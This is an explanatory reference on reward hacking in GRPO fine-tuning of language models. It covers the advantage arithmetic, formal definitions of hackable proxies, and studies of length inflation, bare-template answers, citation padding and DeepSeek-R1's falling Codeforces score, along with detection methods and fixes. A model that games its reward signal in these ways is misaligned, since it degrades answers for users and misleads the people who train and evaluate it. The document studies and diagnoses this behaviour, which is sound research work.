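# Reward hacking in GRPO fine-tuning: length inflation, repetition and sentinel outputs, and how to detect them

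## How GRPO turns a reward into training, and what counts as reward hacking

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models. For each training prompt, the model writes several answers and a scoring procedure gives each one a number. The algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

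The reward is the only information about quality that enters the update, so GRPO reinforces a bad answer that scores well just as it reinforces a good one. In reward hacking, the score rises because training exploits flaws in the reward, while the quality that the designers want stalls or falls. In language models, this often shows in the text, which may grow longer, repeat itself or shrink to a stock phrase.

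### One training step

The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is an answer sampled from it during training, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network, the "critic", alongside the policy to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the critic roughly doubles memory and compute, and it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or can only be 0 or 1. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares each answer with the others in its group.

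One step runs as follows.

1. A frozen copy of the current policy writes $G$ rollouts for a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.
2. A reward function scores each rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the rollout's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. A clip limits how far one batch can push a token.
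6. It applies a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. In code this penalty is part of the same update as the clipped term.

In symbols, with $r_i$ for the score of rollout $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the policy's parameters $\theta$ move so as to increase

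$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

where the clipped term for each token is

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups, $S_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ is a position in its text. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the frozen copy's. $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip, $D_{i,t}$ is the penalty, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Because $1/T_i$ averages over an answer's tokens, a long bad answer is discouraged less per token than a short one.

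The clip removes the incentive to raise a token's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ in a rollout with a positive advantage, or to lower it below $1-\varepsilon$ in one with a negative advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a rollout with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 until the next batch. The clip slows changes to the policy but doesn't affect their direction, so over many batches the policy can move as far as the reward leads it. Settings vary widely. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used $\varepsilon = 10$, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip applies.

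The penalty $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model. The estimate is $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For example, if the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, $x = 0.5$ and the penalty is about 0.19. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so it is not part of the advantage.

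A larger $\beta$ makes the KL term keep the policy closer to the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, while *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, set it to 0, which turns the penalty off. DeepSeek also replaced R1's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured drift from before the replacement, whether good or bad.

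### A group of four, by hand

Suppose a checker gives 1 to an accepted answer and 0 to any other, and that one rollout in four passes. The mean is 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for the rollout that passed and −0.25 for each of the others. Their squares average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The other possible groups work out in the same way:

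| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of an accepted rollout | Advantage of a rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none in group |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

By this arithmetic, a lone success in a group gets the largest push, whether the answer was correct or only got past the checker. An exploit that succeeds once while every other answer in its group fails is therefore strongly reinforced, which makes it more likely to spread.

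The advantage also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between rewards. If a scorer replaces the 0/1 checker and gives 0.71 to one rollout and 0.70 to the other three, the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. So if the scorer adds 0.01 for a longer answer and the rollouts are otherwise tied, training favors the longer answer as strongly as if the gap were a full point. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so padding in a high-scoring answer is reinforced along with the sentence that raised its score.

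The last two rows of the table are zero-variance groups, where the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets every advantage to 0. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the clipped part of the objective and its gradient are zero for any parameter values, leaving only the KL term, if the run has one.

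*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had solved each problem in either all of 512 attempts or none. The advantage signal vanished on these problems, and the KL term dominated the update.

Much of the literature treats groups with no reward variance as wasted compute. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists remedies, including DAPO, which resamples when a group has no variance, and GRESO, which predicts and skips uninformative prompts. These groups also matter for reward hacking because once an exploit fills a whole group, all its rollouts score the same, and the reward provides no gradient on that prompt to undo the exploit. If $\beta$ is zero, only updates from other prompts can still change the policy, and those updates may well reward the same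 exploit.

### Where the score comes from

GRPO can use any numeric reward. In practice, the reward comes from a reward model, an LLM judge, or a hand-written rule or verifier, and each captures only part of what makes an answer good.

A reward model is a neural network trained on preference data. People or another model compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. It usually receives the prompt and the full answer but has no access to the facts the answer is about, so its scores reflect statistical patterns in what past raters liked. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining many criteria into one number favours traits that are easy to learn, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

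An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. Its prompt can include a correct reference answer or a list of criteria, so that the grade doesn't rest only on the judge's own preferences. The text of the answer can still influence the grade in ways the developer did not foresee. Wang and colleagues add that the reward has the same blind spots as the judge.

A rule or verifier scores an answer by a fixed procedure. It may compare the final number with a known solution, run a program against test cases, count words, or look for a required tag. Such a check is exact but covers only the property it tests, so a wrong derivation that ends in the right number passes, as does a program that fails only on inputs the tests leave out. Some verifiers are small models, and the cautions about judges apply to them too.

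*DeepSeek-R1* used several rewards that covered different parts of the same answer. For mathematics, a rule checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a set place such as a box. For code, a compiler ran the program against test cases. A format rule checked that the reasoning was inside the right tags. For general questions, a helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while a safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training.

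Adding rewards together creates another way for a policy to hack them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. In their example, the policy answered a problem on remainders in eight tokens, with a wrong number in a box. Neither reward was faulty on its own, but their sum gave equal credit for being short and being correct, and a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

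### Hackable pairs

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which they can usually measure only on a sample or with a check that takes more work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) introduces an environment where both are easy to measure. The proxy reward is whether a program passes its tests, and the true reward is whether its mathematics is correct.

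Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if that set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

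A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no switch between sets of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

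Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if a harmful change exists anywhere in the set of policies, whatever route training takes. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict reading because nobody can predict which policies an optimiser will pass through. As a result, almost every proxy is hackable. They proved that, over all policies that choose at random, as language models do, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is the same for every policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem along with a corrected version of another, under which useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies.

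### From a pair of rewards to a single run

Knowing that the proxy is hackable is therefore little help in judging a training run, because any imperfect proxy is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that hackability doesn't establish whether the trained policy is good or bad.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. The paper's language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 under the larger model, and a policy trained on the smaller one without any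 penalty for drifting from the base policy scored 9.16.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) looks for the reversal within a single training run. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on a verifier's verdicts.) If the verifier accepts more answers later in the run but fewer answers are correct, the earlier and later policies are the pair that Skalse's definition requires. Suppose $p$ is the share of answers accepted and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as the paper assumes, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 90% while $q$ rises from 20% to 60%, the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 36% even though the reward has risen.

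The two criteria can classify the same run differently. If the proxy climbs throughout a run while true reward starts at 0.50, peaks at 0.62 and ends at 0.55, the run is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion, because the final policy beats the base, but it is by Moya and colleagues' criterion from the peak onwards. The second is more useful for monitoring a run because it shows when to stop. Neither covers a proxy that climbs by exploiting a flaw while quality stays flat, which is common enough with padded answers that it ought to count as reward hacking too.

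Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot show whether all the accepted answers are right. Suppose a monitor has every prompt, answer and verdict, and all the policy's parameters, but no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A run in which all accepted answers are right can then leave the same record as a run in which some are wrong. The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the reward, for example from a person who knows the subject and reads fifty rollouts.

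### Three symptoms and one test

Three symptoms recur in documented cases. Length inflation means that answers get longer without a matching gain in true reward. Repetition means that the policy reuses the same words, sentences or steps to fill space or collect a reward again. A sentinel output is a phrase, symbol or answer template that the policy collapses to and gives nearly unchanged for every prompt.

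"Sentinel output" is this reference's own label, since papers use several names for this kind of output. Li and colleagues call their eight-token answer a "bare template". *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train legal reasoning models on surface features of the text, and logged the true reward without training on it. It uses the term "strategic abstention".

A symptom is not a verdict, because answers also lengthen when a model works through harder problems. Each case therefore has to face the same three questions:

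1. Did the proxy reward rise?
2. Did an independent measure of quality rise with it?
3. What changed in the text?

If the first two answers are yes, the run improved, regardless of any change in length. If the proxy rose while quality stalled or fell, that suggests reward hacking, and reading the outputs should then reveal what earned the extra score. If the proxy did not rise, the run may have collapsed, but this is not reward hacking. The second measure is independent only if it does not share the suspected flaw, so scoring new prompts with the same judge does not qualify.

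*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows why all three questions are needed. In its experiments, policies were trained against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact checker recorded the true reward. At the end of training, one weakened verifier gave an average score of 0.940 on 96 held-out items, although the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Answer length did not reveal the problem, since in one run the average fell from 65 words to 57. The number of citations grew instead, from 6.0 to 7.5 per answer in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. With a different verifier, which checked only the final decision, the proxy reward reached 1.000 almost at once because every rollout contained the right decision word. Every group then had zero reward variance, so the reward no longer trained the policy.

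## Answers that double in length under a learned preference model

The clearest evidence of length inflation is a second training run that reaches the same scores with much shorter answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (with 4 and 8 billion parameters), on chat prompts, with rewards from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They then repeated the training with a length correction called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³.

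Both models ran without their "thinking" mode, so the token counts cover only the answer. Each prompt had 8 rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens, and training lasted 400 steps with a KL weight of 0.001. The reward model scored each rollout and a reference answer to the same prompt. A sigmoid function then converted the difference between the two scores to a value between 0 and 1.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
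|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On both benchmarks, an LLM judge compares the model's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt. For AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues report the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if length gave neither side an advantage. They did not adjust Arena-Hard-Auto scores for length, so a higher score there can reflect better answers, the judge's bias towards long ones, or both. AlpacaEval is the better guide to quality here, but its adjustment covers only length, so a bias towards headings or a confident tone can still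 affect the result.

Plain GRPO raised the 4B model's reward, but the model's length-controlled win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 and its answers on that benchmark grew to 2.7 times their earlier length. This meets the definition of reward hacking. The 8B model's length-controlled win rate rose by 3.3 points, but its answers also doubled in length. The GR³ run scored higher on both benchmarks with answers about as long as the untrained model's, so the extra thousand tokens brought no measurable benefit.

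With GR³, the 4B model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers grew by only a fifth, so a high score on that benchmark is not in itself a sign of padding. Li and colleagues give one score per model, so differences of two points could be noise, but the differences in length are far too large to be noise.

### Preference data in which longer answers win

In most preference datasets, the longer answer in a pair is more often the preferred one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer matches the preference label for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human ratings of answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences).

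These imbalances are modest, but the reward models trained on the data favored length much more strongly. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. They traced this to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the model's confidence stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests it learned little from them. A small set of easy pairs accounted for most of the confident predictions, and the longer answer usually won in those pairs. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer.

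*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in a reward model trained on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The reward model agreed with them in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where the better answer was shorter, which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy of about 70% obscures this difference. During reinforcement learning, the reward model constantly has to score good, concise rollouts against padded ones, where it is least accurate.

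Longer answers can be more informative, so the raters' preference for them may be partly justified. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training came from length. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement at a fixed length accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The WebGPT figure is rough because answers grew so much that their lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where they overlapped more, the figure was 15%.

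The same paper then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers on length alone, giving the highest score to those of a set target length. Policies trained on this rule beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, according to a simulated panel of LLM judges. Policies trained on the learned reward models had won 58%, 58% and 63%.

This result is easy to over-read, because training on the length rule changed more than length. On WebGPT, the trained policy averaged 118 tokens, yet it did better against the starting model than a baseline that kept the longest of eight sampled answers and averaged 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

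### Four equally good answers

Singhal and colleagues used PPO, while Chen and colleagues used PPO and ReMax, a simpler method without a critic. Neither paper used GRPO, where a reward lead of 0.01 can count as much as a lead of a full point, so even a small length bias can have a large effect.

Suppose four answers of equal quality $q$ are 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long, and the reward model adds 0.001 per token. The average length is 700 tokens, so the rewards differ from their mean by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.224. If the bias were ten times smaller, the differences and the standard deviation would both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio would stay the same.

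| Length | Reward with 0.001 per token | Reward with 0.0001 per token | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $q$ + 0.40 | $q$ + 0.04 | −1.34 |
| 600 | $q$ + 0.60 | $q$ + 0.06 | −0.45 |
| 800 | $q$ + 0.80 | $q$ + 0.08 | +0.45 |
| 1,000 | $q$ + 1.00 | $q$ + 0.10 | +1.34 |

In general, if $r_i = q + kT_i$, where $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ and $k$ is any positive bias, then

$$A_i=\frac{k\,(T_i-\bar T)}{k\,\operatorname{std}(T_1,\dots,T_G)}=\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\operatorname{std}(T_1,\dots,T_G)}$$

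where $\bar T$ is the group's average length. Both $k$ and $q$ cancel. The result holds as long as any constant that the software adds to the denominator is negligible beside the spread of rewards.

The size of the bias matters again once the answers differ in quality. Suppose the 400-token answer is better than the others by 0.5. With a bias of 0.001 per token, it has an advantage of 0.51 and the longest answer has 1.18, so training still favours padding over quality. With a bias of 0.0001 per token, the better answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have negative advantages. A slight bias therefore causes harm in groups where the answers are about equally good.

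If an implementation leaves out the division, the advantages in the table become ±0.3 and ±0.1 for the larger bias and ±0.03 and ±0.01 for the smaller one, so a small bias produces only small advantages.

### Taking length out of the reward model

One remedy is to correct the reward model before policy training starts. Singhal and colleagues did this by removing preference pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. (DeepSeek also balanced the lengths in its preference data for R1.) On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely above chance. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing, so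 a reward model can evidently pick up a length bias from something other than how often longer answers win.

Chen and colleagues changed the reward model's network rather than its training data. Their model, ODIN, has two outputs computed from shared features. The sum of the two is trained to predict which answer people preferred. Additional loss terms push one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the uncorrelated output.

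The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. At equal answer length, GPT-4 rated policies trained with ODIN higher than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and so did eight student raters in a small study. However, removing the correlation with length didn't make the reward model good at recognising concise answers. ODIN was right on only 45.4% of the pairs in which the shorter answer was better.

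A verifier has no preference data to balance, so neither correction applies to it. Many developers therefore leave the original reward unchanged and add a length term during training.

### Why a length penalty can reward extreme brevity

The simplest such term subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each token, so that $r_i' = r_i - \lambda T_i$. Chen and colleagues found that this improved the balance between quality and length, though less than ODIN did. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar penalty, scaled to the spread of the rewards. On two of their three datasets, the reward did not rise during training. On the third, answers became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO.

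Suppose all four answers are wrong and a verifier gives each of them 0. Without a length penalty, this is a zero-variance group and the reward has no effect on the policy. With a penalty, the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest gets −1.34, for any $\lambda$ above zero. Training then shortens the answers to problems that the model cannot yet solve.

A lower $\lambda$ doesn't help in such groups. In Li and colleagues' experiments, answers shrank quickly and the task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried. Training collapsed when they tested a penalty from Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 model.

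Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes this shortcut, but other side effects remain. Li and colleagues tested such a penalty, designed by Arora and Zanette, on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The penalty depends on how many standard deviations a correct answer's length is from the group's average. Rollouts on easy problems have nearly equal lengths, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens are penalized heavily. Long answers to hard problems are penalized only lightly because lengths there vary widely.

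Accuracy on MATH500, the easier of two benchmarks, fell to 60.5% at the stronger of two settings, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, the harder benchmark, accuracy matched plain GRPO and answers still averaged over 10,000 tokens. In one MATH-style example, the model had to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees anticlockwise. It wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

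A fixed length limit had the opposite weakness, lowering accuracy on hard problems that needed more tokens. With a 4,000-token limit, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on MATH500 but scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO.

In chat, a reward model gives graded scores, and no score marks an answer as correct. Li and colleagues tried applying the length penalty only to answers that scored above a cut-off. They tested several cut-offs, and each produced lower reward than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the untrained model.

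### GR³: multiplying the reward instead

GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that decreases with length:

$$\hat r_i = r_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,T_i/\bar T}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A reward of 0 stays 0 at any length, so a group of wrong answers gives no incentive to be brief. Among equally good answers, the shorter ones score higher, as intended. Dividing by the group's average length also allows longer answers on hard problems, where all the answers tend to be long.

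Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ with a short trial at the start of training. They take the largest $\alpha$ at which a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length would have a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and code but 0.00133 for chat.

The sigmoid is a likely reason that such a weak factor nearly halved the length of chat answers. With $\alpha = 0.00133$, a good answer of 1,000 tokens loses about 0.0011 more reward than one of 400 tokens in the group above. While rollouts score close to the reference answer, differences in quality change the reward by much more than that and decide which rollouts score higher. Once rollouts score far above the reference, the sigmoid flattens and length can affect the reward more than quality does. For example, the final reward differs by only 0.0006 between raw leads of 7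 and 8 points. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that answers lengthened early in the GR³ runs and shortened later, whereas under plain GRPO they grew throughout.

In mathematics, where the reward came from a verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for plain GRPO. On code, a model of the same size scored slightly lower with GR³ than without it (41.6 against 42.4 on LiveCodeBench) but used about a third fewer tokens. The paper calls the method "lossless", which fits most of its results but not all.

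Normalisation makes the advantages in a group average zero, so when nearly every answer has the top reward, good answers of above-average length get negative advantages. Li and colleagues prove that this happens however small $\alpha$ is. They discard groups in which every answer has the top reward, but this removes only the extreme case.

### QGLAS: a bonus that cannot change the sign

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as GR³ can flip an advantage's sign because they alter rewards before the algorithm computes advantages. A good but long answer may drop below the group's average reward, or a mediocre short one may rise above it.

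To measure how often this happens, they applied GR³ to stored groups of rollouts and compared the advantages before and after. They did this first with the original graded (dense) rewards, then with those rewards converted to 0 or 1 at four different cut-offs, keeping the answers and their lengths the same.

| Source of the reward | Signs reversed, graded rewards | Signs reversed, rewards converted to 0 or 1 |
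|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| LLM judge with a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| LLM judge giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

Graded rewards within a group often lie close together, so a small difference in reward due to length can move an answer across the group average. This is less likely with 0/1 rewards, because a wide gap separates good answers from bad ones.

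The 11.73% figure does not describe Li and colleagues' chat runs, because Weng and colleagues used a less steep version of the sigmoid and $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 200 times the value in those runs. Their setting still passed the 99.9% check, so the check does not prevent reversals.

A reversal could also help, by cancelling out a reward model's bias toward padding. Weng and colleagues tested this by training a version of GR³ that set every reversed advantage to zero. Its answers were about as short as with ordinary GR³, roughly a third shorter than without length control. The share of benchmark gains that remained under length control rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, so in this setting the reversals did more harm than good.

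Their own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), avoids reversals by design. It works in four steps.

1. It computes the advantages from the quality rewards alone.
2. It takes the answers with a positive advantage and finds their average length.
3. It adds a bonus to those that are shorter than this average. The bonus grows with the relative saving in tokens, up to a cap.
4. It makes the bonus larger when the favoured answers have similar rewards and smaller when their rewards differ clearly.

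All other advantages stay unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS kept 102.0% of the gain from training without length control, with answers 32% shorter. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, it kept 98.4%, against 70.2% for GR³ at similar length. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS scored about three points higher than GR³, and the lead appeared in all three repeated runs. It also held when the benchmark's scoring adjusted for length and when a different LLM judge graded the same answers.

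QGLAS assumes that the reward model is right about which answers deserve reinforcement. In the group of four equally good answers, the biased reward model gives positive advantages only to the answers of 800 and 1,000 tokens. With the paper's main settings, QGLAS raises the advantage of the 800-token answer from 0.45 to about 0.66 and leaves that of the longest at 1.34. The two shortest answers still have negative advantages, so training continues to suppress them. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat a faulty quality reward as a separate problem. QGLAS can reduce the number of tokens used when the reward is sound, but a reward model that overrates long answers needs to be corrected itself.

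### The same reward model without the doubling

Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B without any length control, but their results differ sharply from those of Li and colleagues. Average length across three benchmarks rose by only 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Both groups used the same reward model and passed its scores through a sigmoid. Weng and colleagues trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies the clip to whole answers instead of single tokens, for 1,000 steps on 13,000 open-ended prompts, with three repeats.

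| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Length-controlled score before | Length-controlled score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-v2, Creative Writing | 16.53 | 48.20 | 18.93 | 46.20 | 2,004 | 2,638 |
| Arena-Hard-v2, Hard Prompts | 15.63 | 21.03 | 15.03 | 16.60 | 6,823 | 7,149 |
| IFBench | 29.22 | 26.89 | not applicable | not applicable | 2,548 | 2,834 |

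Several differences could explain why the answers did not double. This implementation omitted the division by the standard deviation, so a small length bias would have stayed small. The token counts also include the model's thinking, which may hide a larger change in the final answers. The prompts and length limits differed too, and no experiment has separated these causes.

Across the three benchmarks, length was also a poor guide to quality. Creative writing answers grew by 32%, the largest percentage increase, yet most of their score gain remained after adjusting for length. Hard Prompts answers grew by only 5%, but the same adjustment cut their gain from 5.4 points to 1.6. The score fell on IFBench, which uses programs instead of a judge to check whether answers follow precise instructions.

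GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score fell much more steeply, from 53.00 to 40.11, although its answers grew by less than 10% on average. A developer who monitored only length would have missed the drop. The same training raised the model's creative-writing score from 47.53 to 80.57, so whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the quality the designers wanted.

Length alone therefore does not show whether a run was hacked. Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with an LLM judge's overall score as the reward. The model's answers averaged 4,248 tokens, slightly longer than under the reward model, but its IFBench score rose to 32.88.

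## DeepSeek-R1: preference reward rises while coding performance falls

DeepSeek balanced the lengths of the answers in the preference data for R1's helpfulness reward model, but reward hacking still occurred. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run in which the reward rises while the model gets worse at Codeforces, a set of competitive-programming problems.

### How DeepSeek built the reward model

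DeepSeek trained R1 in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, rules could check the answers. The second added general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play, which rules can't check, so DeepSeek used reward models for these. It built the helpfulness reward model in four steps.

1. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, compared two answers to the same request. It did so four times per pair, with the answers in random order, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position.
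2. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.
3. It made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole dataset.
4. It trained a network with R1's architecture, plus an output for a single score, on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

The judging prompt also instructed DeepSeek-V3 to consider whether answers were concise. Because the reward model scored only the final summary, longer reasoning could not by itself raise the reward. But DeepSeek-V3 produced the labels, so the reward model learned DeepSeek-V3's preferences, which only partly match people's.

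### Rising reward, falling Codeforces score

The published evidence of hacking is one figure and a short paragraph. The reward trends upward as Codeforces performance declines, but neither the caption nor the text gives values for either curve or the step at which they diverge.

DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which can lead it to give high scores to answers that people would not prefer, but does not name the bias. Length could still be the cause, because even when it is balanced across the whole dataset, longer answers can win on some kinds of request and shorter ones on others. Singhal and colleagues found that reward still correlated strongly with length on one dataset after balancing. The bias could equally involve tone or layout. DeepSeek also trained the reward model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no limit when scoring, so a very long summary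 would have been unlike anything in the training data.

The case therefore shows that balancing lengths across a dataset does not prevent reward hacking, but it leaves open which feature the policy exploited.

It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the reward model's errors. The preference pairs covered only non-reasoning questions, while Codeforces tests programming, so training on general requests might erode coding skill even if every score were fair. GRPO may also have reinforced poor reasoning when the summary after it scored well, because the helpfulness model scores only the summary. DeepSeek could have separated these causes by asking people to rate the general answers from the same run, or by repeating the run with a sounder reward, but the appendix describes neither check.

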